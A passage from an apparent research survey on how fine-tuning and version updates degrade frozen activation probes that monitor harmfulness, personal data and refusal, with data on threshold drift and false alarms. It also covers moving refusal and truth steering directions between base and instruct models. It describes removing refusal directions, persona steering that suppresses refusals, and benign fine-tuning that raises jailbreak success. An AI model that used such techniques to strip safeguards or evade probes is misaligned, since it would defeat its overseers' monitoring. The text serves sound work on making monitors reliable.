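The order changes again at strict thresholds. Duan also measured the share of positive examples that each probe detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The median loss was 12 percentage points for high stakes, 10 for harmfulness, 7 for personal data and 3 for refusal. The high-stakes probes lost this much detection even though their AUC fell by only 0.014. These detection losses are noisy because the 1% limit allows only one or two false positives in a test set with 150 negative examples.

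### Refitted probes

In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model and compared it with the frozen one. The new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. For example, if the frozen probe's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, recovering 98% of the loss would give the new probe an AUC of 0.948.

In most of these cells, the property was still linearly decodable, but along a different direction. Duan concludes that fine-tuning moves the signal without erasing it. Duan's success in repairing frozen probes without new labels, in a larger set of cells, supports this conclusion. It is reasonable for a typical cell, but a median cannot rule out a real loss of information in a minority of the 768 cells that had a big drop.

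### Three training sets at three doses

Shire and Kim studied how the content and amount of training affect a harmfulness probe. They fitted the probe on the Mistral-7B base model, then trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps. Alpaca contains general instructions and answers, HH-harmless contains conversations that Anthropic collected to train harmless assistants, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains questions and answers about safety. The learning rate and the number of available examples were the same for all three. Shire and Kim also confirmed that each adapter left the activations exactly unchanged before its first training step.

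The table shows how each adapter affected the frozen probe. The third column gives the typical factor, averaged over layers, by which the false-positive rate was above or below its 1% target. The other columns are for layer 12, where the probe worked best on the base model. The last three columns describe the shift in the mean benign activation, as in the theory section's example of PKU-SafeRLHF after 25 steps.

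| Training data | Steps | Miss of the 1% target | Change in detection | Length of shift | Cosine with probe | Movement along probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1.6× | +4 points | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1.4× | +3 points | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 1.5× | +3 points | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 14× | +38 points | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 |
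| HH-harmless | 100 | 6.7× | +22 points | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.3 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 6.1× | +21 points | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 10× | +27 points | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 4.6× | +11 points | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | about 6× | +19 points | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca had almost no effect on the false-positive rate. Both safety datasets raised it several-fold, with the worst case, 34 times the target, at layer 14 after 25 steps on HH-harmless. Sampling noise alone would typically make the rate miss its target by a factor of about 1.4, because about ten benign prompts determine the threshold.

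All nine shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, with cosines below 0.06, but the small differences between the cosines still mattered. The cosines for the safety datasets were larger than at least 93% of those expected from random directions, while those for Alpaca were smaller than most. Ranking the six safety runs by movement along the probe gives exactly the same order as ranking them by change in detection. The safety shifts were also longer, but Shire and Kim found that their angle contributed more to the damage than their length.

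Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after only 25 steps for every dataset, although they had predicted that more training would do more damage. The shift was also largest at 25 steps and had shrunk by 39% to 56% after 100 steps, possibly because the adapter first learns a crude change that affects every input and later confines it to the inputs that need it. Nobody has tested this explanation. Bakker and Louizos also found no consistent effect from more training data, since doubling the number of examples made the loss larger in two settings and smaller in the other two.

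Each row comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between random seeds. The difference between Alpaca and the safety datasets is probably too large and consistent to be due to the seed, but the difference between 100 and 400 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF could be.

Another flaw in the HH-harmless runs is that the training data included some test prompts. Shire and Kim removed training conversations that opened with a test prompt, but some test prompts appeared later in the remaining conversations. The adapter had seen 55 test prompts after 25 steps and 763 after 400, by which point these made up about 8% of the benign test prompts and 6% of the harmful ones. The overlap is unlikely to have caused the damage, which remained when Shire and Kim removed the overlapping prompts and was greatest after 25 steps, when the overlap was smallest. PKU-SafeRLHF had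 no such overlap and gives the cleaner comparison with Alpaca.

### New directions in LoRA's weights

The algebra of LoRA limits where an update can write at each layer but doesn't determine which directions training will choose. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for a pattern in the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate channels:

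*W* = Σ *σ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

Each channel takes the part of the input along *v*ᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value *σ*ᵢ, and outputs it along *u*ᵢ. The channels with the largest singular values influence the output most.

"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" compares the output directions of the ten strongest channels in a fine-tuned matrix with every output direction in the original matrix. It calls a new direction an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original direction is below a chosen limit. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in versions of Llama-2-7B trained on code or mathematics, and in the much smaller RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with limits of 0.6 to 0.9, and mostly made small changes to the existing channels.

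In the Llama-2 models, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 update trained on mathematics had none. One would therefore expect them in the rank-16 adapters that Duan and Shire and Kim used. The intruder dimensions grew stronger during training, and their number rose with the size of the dataset up to a point.

An intruder dimension is not outside the space that the old directions span. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine of only 1/64 with every one of 4,096 perpendicular directions and still be an equal mixture of them all. A probe's weight vector is also a mixture of many directions, so it can overlap with an intruder even though no single old direction does. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the new channel contributes approximately

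*σ*(*v* · *h*)(*w* · *u*)

to the probe's score. The contribution is large only if the channel is strong, the input activates it, and its output direction overlaps with the probe.

When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the models got better again at predicting pretraining text and lost little of their new skill. These directions therefore affect inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning task, so they may also disturb probes for unrelated properties, but the researchers did not test any probes. In their experiments, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, although some settings reversed this, so intruder dimensions are no reason to assume that full fine-tuning would damage a frozen probe less. The box-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues studied still worked about equally well after fine-tuning with and without LoRA.

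To test the idea, a researcher could train a model on the same data with both methods and run the same frozen probe on the two resulting models. If the intruder dimensions in the LoRA model caused the change in the probe's scores, weakening them should restore the scores.

### Similar effects from separate fine-tunes

The available evidence suggests that different adapters disturb an old probe in partly the same way, which matters to a developer who adapts one model for many customers. Duan found that the three safety adapters with different random seeds degraded probes by similar amounts. The cells with big drops under QLoRA also largely matched those under LoRA. About three quarters of the cells that failed under at least one of the two methods failed under both. Some combinations of monitor and layer therefore seem vulnerable to several kinds of training.

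Similar AUC losses could still come from movements in different directions. Shire and Kim's safety runs are more informative because they show the sign of the movement. Fine-tuning on either safety dataset moved benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe in all six runs, although the datasets came from different sources. Shire and Kim present this reading as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause.

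A shared effect on one probe doesn't mean that the whole shift is shared. The cosines are about 0.05, so more than 99% of each shift's squared length is at right angles to the probe, and those parts could point in unrelated directions. The cosine between the HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF shifts would show whether they do, but Shire and Kim compared each shift only with the probe. If the shifts largely agree, a correction fitted for one safety adapter might also work for the next.

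### Does training on a topic break that topic's probe?

The dose series makes it tempting to conclude that a probe fails when the training data concern the property it measures. Laubrock's experiment, in which adding authorship judgments to ordinary SFT data greatly increased the damage to authorship probes at the last token, supports the same conclusion. Duan's results are mixed. For a subset of the fine-tuning cells, Duan reports how the probes did after the personal-data adapter and after safety training:

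| Probe | After personal-data training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Large loss | Equally large loss |
| Harmfulness | Small loss (0.017) | Most of the damage |
| Refusal | Almost no loss | Almost no loss |

Only the harmfulness probe fits the simple rule. The personal-data probe lost between 0.13 and 0.15 after every update in this subset, including those that did not train on personal data. The full benchmark confirms this. Only two of its seven fine-tuning updates, the personal-data adapter and its merged copy, concerned personal data, and they account for 120 of the probe's 420 fine-tuning cells. At least 344 of the 420 cells had a big drop. Even if these included all 120 on-topic cells, at least 224 of the 300 cells from general or safety training must also have had one.

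Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or an address is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent along directions where activations vary little. An update for any purpose could then easily disturb that representation. This explanation is plausible but untested. A harmful request is more likely to affect how the model interprets the whole prompt, which would give a probe a stronger signal.

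Safety training left the refusal probe almost intact, which makes it an exception in the opposite direction. Duan takes this as evidence that retraining a behaviour need not damage the monitor for it. But the probe's labels record whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refused it. The probe therefore measured a property of the prompt, which safety training would not be expected to remove, and the result is weak evidence about probes for the model's own refusals.

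The refusal and harmfulness probes measure nearly the same thing, the harmfulness of a request, with different prompts. The same adapters caused big drops in at most 12% of fine-tuning cells for one and in at least half for the other. Part of the difference comes from the refusal probe's higher starting AUC. Wording may explain more of it, because Duan's split may have let the probe rely on familiar phrases, and such probes tend to survive updates. Tsatsos's XSTest probes, tested on groups of prompts held out of training, reached AUCs of about 0.87 to 0.95, well below Duan's median of 0.993.

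Bakker and Louizos complicate this explanation, because their XSTest probes lost much more after refusal training. Some of the disagreement arises because they report the mean over six layers, while Duan reports the median over all cells, including those for quantised models. If one layer lost 0.30 and the other five lost nothing, the mean loss would be 0.05 and the median zero. Even so, Bakker and Louizos's mean loss of 0.081 on Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used, is hard to reconcile with Duan's finding of big drops in at most 12% of fine-tuning cells. Differences in the safety data or training settings could explain the rest of the disagreement.

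Bakker and Louizos trained their models only on refusals, so their experiment cannot show whether other training would have done the same damage. Shire and Kim included only one dataset from outside the topic, Alpaca, which differs from the safety datasets in format, answer length and style as well as in subject. Training on harmless conversations in the format of HH-harmless would separate the effect of topic from that of format.

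## Steering tests: refusal and truth directions moved between models

A frozen probe can keep ranking prompts correctly after fine-tuning even if the model no longer uses the direction the probe reads. To test whether the model still uses it, researchers take a direction from one version of a model, add it to or remove it from the activations of another version, and measure the change in behaviour. Truth directions from base models steered instruct models about as well as the instruct models' own directions. Refusal directions from base models were usually much less effective in instruct models, although refusal directions from instruct models have worked in base models.

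### What steering requires beyond reading

Let *R* be a model's tendency to refuse, measured for example as the log-odds that its answer begins with a refusal. Let *g* be the gradient of *R* with respect to the activation *x* at some layer, so *g* describes how the later layers respond to small changes there. Adding a small vector *r* changes *R* by about

*g* · *r*,

and removing the component along the unit vector *r̂* changes it by about

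−(*r̂* · *x*)(*g* · *r̂*).

A probe along *r* works as long as *r* · *x* differs between classes, regardless of *g*. Fine-tuning can change the later layers, and therefore the direction of *g*, without changing the activations at the probe's layer. The probe would then be as accurate as before, but steering along *r* would have a different effect. Real steering vectors are too large for these approximations to be exact, but their effect still depends on the later layers.

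Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a model has two directions that can each produce refusal, it might still refuse after one is removed.

### Instruct directions in base models

Arditi and colleagues found the first evidence that base models share a refusal direction with their chat models. They applied the refusal directions of chat models to the activations of four base models and found that the directions also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models. They did not steer the base models, so the directions might have represented harmfulness without affecting what the models wrote.

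Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, ran the steering test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Without steering, the three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", which misses some refusals worded differently.

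Difference-in-means directions were computed from 32 pairs of instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also caused refusals of harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat model's direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. This is good evidence that these two base models use the direction rather than merely contain it.

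The results differed for LLaMA 1, whose chat version is Vicuna. Adding the directions still induced refusals in the base model, but the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing a direction did not stop the base model from refusing. It did stop Vicuna from refusing, but only when the direction came from Vicuna itself.

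Kissane and colleagues suspected that the difference came from pretraining data. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release, so their web text could include its refusals, while LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT. Commenters added that these developers may have filtered the data or included synthetic instructions, in which case the "base" models did not learn from raw web text alone. Such data cannot be the only source of refusals, because a follow-up comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, trained on an older public text collection, refused 13% of harmful requests.

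### Truth directions in both versions

Du and colleagues tested transfer from base models to instruct models. For truth, they used the same kind of difference-in-means direction as in their probe experiments. They prompted the model with four worked examples and a new statement, followed by "This statement is:", so that it would answer TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to make the model label false statements true, or subtracted it to make the model label true statements false. They intervened on layers 8 to 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8 to 13 in Mistral-7B.

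Their measure is the share of the largest possible change that steering achieved. Let *P* be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE, and *P̃* the same difference after steering. For false statements, the effect is

(*P̃* − *P*)/(1 − *P*).

For example, if *P* rises from −0.9 to 0.7, the increase is 1.6 out of a possible 1.9, so the effect is 0.84. For true statements, the target is −1 instead of 1. The table shows the published effects averaged over the six datasets.

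| Steered model | Own direction | Base model's direction | Range with base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.66–0.92 |
| Llama instruct | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.89 |

The base direction did at least as well as the steered model's own direction in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in the exception it was only 0.03 worse. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so the base direction's slight advantage could come from a longer vector having a larger effect rather than from a better direction.

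These results show more than the probe results do, because the later layers of the instruct models must still respond to the old direction. But the test covers only a forced choice between two words, and it only adds or subtracts the direction, so it doesn't show whether the models need that direction to judge truth. The worked examples also give both versions the same task in the same format, which makes transfer easier.

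### Base refusal directions in instruct models

For refusal, Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to choose each model's direction from 128 harmful AdvBench instructions and 128 harmless Alpaca instructions. They then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, counting answers that opened with a refusal phrase.

Each cell of the table gives three refusal rates in per cent: without steering, when steering with the model's own direction, and when steering with the transferred direction. The researchers removed the direction when testing harmful requests and added it when testing harmless ones.

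| Transfer | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base to Tulu SFT | 99 / 79 / 99 | 1 / 100 / 85 |
| Llama base to Meta's instruct | 98 / 1 / 95 | 0 / 100 / 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B base to instruct | 98 / 0 / 87 | 2 / 75 / 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base to chat | 85 / 4 / 13 | 3 / 68 / 27 |
| Tulu SFT to Meta's instruct | 98 / 1 / 36 | 0 / 100 / 98 |

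Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that base directions transfer only to a limited extent. The results for Meta's instruct model and for Gemma support this well, since the transferred direction had at most about a tenth of the effect of the model's own. Qwen is an exception because removing its base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. This was nearly nine tenths of the effect of removing the chat model's own direction, although adding the base direction was much less effective.

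The Tulu SFT model is a poor test of removal because removing its own direction also had little effect, lowering refusals only from 99% to 79%. Adding the base direction worked well in this model, which Du and colleagues call an abnormal case. They suggest that the SFT model is inherently prone to refuse and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Meta's instruct model. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the instruct model's other results. It refused 98% of harmless requests when the Tulu direction was added and all of them when its own was added, so it could easily be steered into refusing, though not with the base direction.

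The base direction was also weak in the Llama base model. Removing it there lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, though adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 59%. So the direction may have failed to transfer partly because it was poor to begin with.

### Does refusal transfer better towards the base model?

Du and colleagues state in their introduction that refusal directions transfer only from post-trained models to base models. They tested only transfer from base to post-trained models, and rely on Kissane and colleagues for the reverse. Both teams tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so their results can be roughly compared. For Qwen, removing a refusal direction taken from the other model worked both ways. For Gemma, removing the chat model's direction from the base model worked, but the reverse mostly failed.

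Rotation of the direction during post-training cannot by itself explain why transfer works better one way than the other. Du and colleagues report very low cosines between the Llama base direction and the two post-trained ones, but cosine similarity is symmetric. If each model used one direction and the angle between them were the only problem, transfer should be about equally poor both ways.

Differences in method could explain some of the asymmetry. Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the vector they added, while Du and colleagues always added it at its original length. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction has only 30% of the intended effect along that direction at equal length, but tripling its length raises this to 90%. Length can't explain the failed removals, because removal depends only on where the vector points.

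How much removing a direction changes the refusal rate depends on the starting rate. Suppose the removal lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 on every prompt. A chat model that refuses 98% of harmful requests would still refuse 87%, while a base model that refuses 48% would drop to 11%. The same effect would look like a failure in the chat model and a success in the base model. Du and colleagues measured exactly this drop from 98% to 87% in Gemma. Removing the chat model's own direction reduced refusals far more, so the base direction was certainly worse there, but the raw percentages make the comparison between the two routes look more informative than it is.

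Another possible reason is that base models refuse too seldom to give a good estimate. Both teams contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, and did not sort them by what the model did. Imagine that every harmful prompt adds a harmfulness vector *h* to the activation, and every prompt the model is about to refuse adds a refusal vector *q*. Let *p* be the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The difference in means is then

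*r* = *h* + *pq*.

If *h* and *q* are perpendicular and equally long, removing *r* from the activation of a refused harmful prompt takes away a share

*p*(1 + *p*)/(1 + *p*²)

of the refusal component, whichever model the prompt runs through.

| Model that supplies the direction | Refuses harmful / harmless | *p* | Refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama instruct | 98% / 0% | 0.98 | 99% |
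| Average base model in Kissane and colleagues' study | 48% / 3% | 0.45 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 21% / 1% | 0.20 | 23% |

In this example, transfer is asymmetric even though neither *h* nor *q* changes during post-training, because a model that refuses reliably yields a better refusal direction than one that seldom refuses. This difference also explains why the Llama base direction removed so little refusal from the base model itself.

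But the example predicts a cosine of 0.84 between the Llama base and instruct directions, far above the very low value that Du and colleagues found. It also doesn't explain why adding the base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and Meta's instruct model only 8%. Post-training probably changed either how the model represents refusal or how its later layers respond. The prompt format may also have contributed, since the base direction came from the fourth-to-last token of an improvised template and the instruct direction from the last token of Meta's own template.

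An instruct model may also have additional mechanisms that produce refusals, so removing an old one would have less effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one safety direction from instruct models reduced refusals to near zero on standard harmful prompts, but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that models decline for reasons other than safety. If additional mechanisms are the explanation, adding the base direction should still work even where removing it fails. This happened with the Tulu model, but neither intervention worked on Meta's instruct model or Gemma, and only removing the direction worked on Qwen.

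Suspected ChatGPT text in the pretraining data doesn't predict transfer well either. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both came out long after ChatGPT, yet directions from their base models hardly affected their instruct models.

Directions and activations don't always move more easily from later versions of a model to earlier ones. Du and colleagues also copied activations between base and post-trained models while the models judged factual statements, to see whether one model could use the other's knowledge. Activations from the base models almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. The researchers interpret this to mean that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use. If refusal followed the same pattern, a good base direction should have worked in the instruct model.

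Two other results concern behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a model to detect when it was being steered. A perturbation triggered detection in the trained model when it was predicted from that model, but not when it was predicted from the base model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a base model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, using identical prompts, and adds the difference to the base model. According to the title, this induces the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. This is an easier test than moving a direction found inside one model, because the added vector is the change in activations that fine-tuning made.

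To settle whether the asymmetry is real, a researcher could run both routes on the same model pair with the same prompts and a matched range of strengths. Computing the base direction from harmful requests that the base model refused, minus those it answered, would also show how much of the problem comes from the way that direction is estimated.

### Between fine-tunes of one family

Developers fine-tune released instruct models for medicine, law, coding and many other uses. Few published steering tests apply the original model's refusal direction to these fine-tuned models, although the results would matter to anyone who relies on one direction across a whole model family.

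The last row of the refusal table is the closest direct evidence. Adding the Tulu direction to Meta's instruct model worked almost as well as adding the model's own direction, and removing it had about two thirds of the effect of removing the model's own. The directions from these two fine-tunes of the same base thus had much more in common with each other than either had with the base model's direction. However, this is only one pair of models, the transfer was tested only from Tulu to Meta's model, and neither model was fine-tuned from the other.

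This agreement fits the idea that models that refuse reliably yield better refusal directions. Both developers may also have trained on similar example refusals. Different training can still produce different directions in models that share a base, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they applied three methods to the same base models.

A fine-tune of an instruct model starts with refusal already in place, so its refusal direction might move less than it does between the base and instruct models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes strengthening refusal in a domain-specific fine-tune by writing the aligned model's refusal direction into the fine-tune's weights. This can work only if the fine-tune's later layers still respond to that direction. A direct test would add the aligned model's direction and the fine-tune's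 own separately, at several strengths, and compare how often each produces refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

### Drift under benign fine-tuning

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that tested truth and refusal steering, tracks the refusal direction as three chat models are fine-tuned on harmless data. The team trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general Alpaca instructions. They recomputed the direction at several checkpoints and measured its cosine similarity with the original at every layer.

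The direction drifted in all three models, most during the first pass and more gradually after that. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models and was largest in the middle layers in Qwen2, but the deep layers drifted strongly in every model.

The models also became much less safe. The table gives the average success rate across six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks. The last two columns are for models trained with a penalty, described below, on movement along the old refusal direction.

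| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | With early penalty | With early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, so a change of wording could raise the success rate. Wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase, because a separate judge model also rated the answers as much more harmful. Training Llama 2 on school maths problems alone raised the success rate to 51.4%.

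To test whether drift causes the loss of safety, Du, Fan and colleagues held the original direction *r* fixed and penalised changes in *r* · *x* on the training examples. The product *r* · *x* is the score of a frozen probe along *r*, without its offset. A strong penalty early in training reduced both the drift and the attack success rate, with almost no loss of performance on the reasoning task.

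This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that movement along the refusal direction contributes to the loss of refusals, because a penalty may also preserve safety by restricting the update in general. Applying the same penalty to a random direction would help distinguish these explanations. The results also depend on the model and the schedule. A milder penalty throughout training lowered the rate for Llama 3 only to 62.7%. The safety examples account for much of the result in the last column, since another method given the same examples reached 11.0% on Llama 3 and 20.9% on Qwen2.

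The drift could partly result from the lost refusals. In the example with *h* and *q*, suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 40% without changing either vector. The recomputed direction then contains less of *q*, so its cosine with the original is 0.92. Du, Fan and colleagues did not steer the fine-tuned models with the original direction, so we can't tell from their cosines whether it still controls refusal.

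*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried recomputing the refusal direction during fine-tuning, but found the new directions "very unstable". They often could not both induce refusals when added and stop them when removed, so the paper went back to a direction computed before training. However, its training method repeatedly removed that direction from the model's activations, which may have disturbed refusal more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

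These findings are compatible with Shire and Kim's result that their harmfulness probe hardly changed after LoRA training on Alpaca. Their probe averaged over the prompt's tokens, and they fine-tuned a base model for at most 400 steps. Du, Fan and colleagues instead read the last token of a chat prompt, just before the model answers. A fine-tuned model may still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

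### When the direction stays but refusals stop

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied a case in which other parts of the model determine whether a refusal signal has any effect. In the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they computed a refusal direction and a direction for a compliant persona, meaning the model's tendency to present itself as obliging. The two directions were only weakly opposed, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

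Steering towards the compliant persona lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Over half of the resulting answers were incoherent, and 42% complied. Qwen's refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona and refusal vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the persona vector did not simply cancel the refusal vector.

Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not restore Llama's refusals (2.6%), but adding it at later layers raised the refusal rate to as much as 65.5%. Removing the persona component restored refusals to 96.8% at one late layer and 85.9% at another. Removing a random direction at the second of these layers left them at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona prevents later layers from expressing it. In terms of the gradient, the persona changes *g* for the earlier refusal direction.

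They compared steered and unsteered runs of the same model, so their result is not evidence about fine-tuning. But if training on role play or very obliging answers shifted the persona in a similar way, the model could refuse far less even though the old refusal direction stayed in the same place and gave the same readings.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that after real training, too, behaviour can revert substantially while the weight edit behind it mostly remains. The researchers built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model, and the steered behaviour sometimes reverted in this way. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but those changes were nearly perpendicular to the ones that would have undone the edit (average cosine 0.071). The old behaviour must therefore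 have returned through other pathways, which could not have been detected by comparing the direction before and after training.

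## Thresholds that drift while ranking accuracy holds

An update can make a probe's threshold wrong without changing its AUC, as in the nine-prompt example. Shire and Kim measured how often something like this happens when developers release new models. In 11 of their 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved, while the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

### Sixteen public updates at a 1% threshold

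For each update, Shire and Kim trained five versions of a logistic regression probe to detect harmful prompts, using 3,200 labelled prompts for each version. They used only the old model to choose the layer and regularisation strength, based on AUC on held-out prompts. They then set a threshold at which the probe flagged at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts, and applied the whole probe unchanged to the new model.

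Because so few prompts determine a 1% threshold, the team pooled the benign prompts and randomly split them 1,000 times into one part to set the threshold and another to test it. For each split, they computed both models' false-positive rates on the same test prompts at the same threshold, then divided the new model's rate by the old model's. The table gives the average of these ratios. It has 18 rows for 16 updates because two updates appear with two datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix (WGM).

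| Update | Data | False-positive ratio, 1% threshold | False-positive ratio, 5% threshold | Detection at the 1% threshold | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | −0.0058 |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | WGM | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.0039 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | +0.0014 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% | +0.0048 |
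| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WGM | 2.1 | 1.6 | 70% → 80% | +0.0050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.0043 |
| Llama-3 to 3.1, base models | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% | −0.0002 |
| Mistral instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WGM | 0.055 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | −0.0043 |
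| Llama-3 to 3.1, instruct models | WGM | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5, instruct models | WGM | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74% → 70% | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3 to 3.5 mini | WGM | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.0010 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | WGM | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% | +0.0029 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to DPO | WGM | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83% → 84% | +0.0004 |
| OLMo-2 7B, DPO to final | WGM | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83% → 84% | 0.0000 |
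| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | WGM | 0.8 | 0.6 | 83% → 78% | −0.0007 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | WGM | 0.9 | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | −0.0001 |

In all ten tests where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probes also detected a larger share of harmful prompts. They had begun flagging prompts too readily, so the added errors were false alarms. None of the rows would count as stale under Duan's criteria, which use only the AUC.

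Four of the ten increases are borderline because the middle 95% of their ratios includes values below 2. These are the three smallest base-to-instruct increases and the step between the Llama instruct models. The number of doublings falls from ten to five at a looser 5% threshold, where a given shift has a smaller relative effect.

A looser threshold is not clearly safer, however. Even without an update, a threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts will miss its target by chance when tested on others. Shire and Kim checked whether the seven Aegis updates produced larger misses than the old model's. Two of the seven clearly did at the 1% target, and six did at the 5% target, where about fifty benign prompts determine the threshold instead of ten. The smaller sampling noise at 5% makes the drift easier to detect, but Shire and Kim say it doesn't fully explain the difference.

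A small neural network trained on the same activations showed the same effect. Its false positives at least doubled in seven of the first nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe. Hardware differences don't explain the increase either. When the researchers ran one Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, the number of false positives differed by no more than 0.3%.

Das and Fioretto found that their privacy probe lost accuracy in most layers after the same update as in the Qwen2.5-7B row. In that row, the false-positive rate for harmful requests rose only 1.6-fold. If threshold drift explains the privacy probe's loss of accuracy, the privacy scores must have moved more than the harmfulness scores did.

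### More false alarms in one Mistral update, more misses in another

When Mistral-7B v0.1 went from base to instruct, the frozen probe's false-positive rate on Aegis rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the scores are normally distributed, these rates imply that benign scores moved up relative to the threshold by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful scores by about 1.1, so the classes remained almost as far apart as before.

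Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 prompts a deployer receives are harmful. Before the update, the probe would flag about 1,000 benign prompts and 396 harmful ones, so 28% of its alarms would be correct. After the update, it would flag about 15,000 benign prompts and 791 harmful ones, so only 5% would be correct. A reviewer would have to read eleven times as many flagged prompts to find twice as many harmful ones.

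Moving from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model had the opposite effect. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it was, leaving roughly three false positives in a test set of 6,000 prompts. By the same conversion, the scores of both classes had shifted down by nearly one standard deviation. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

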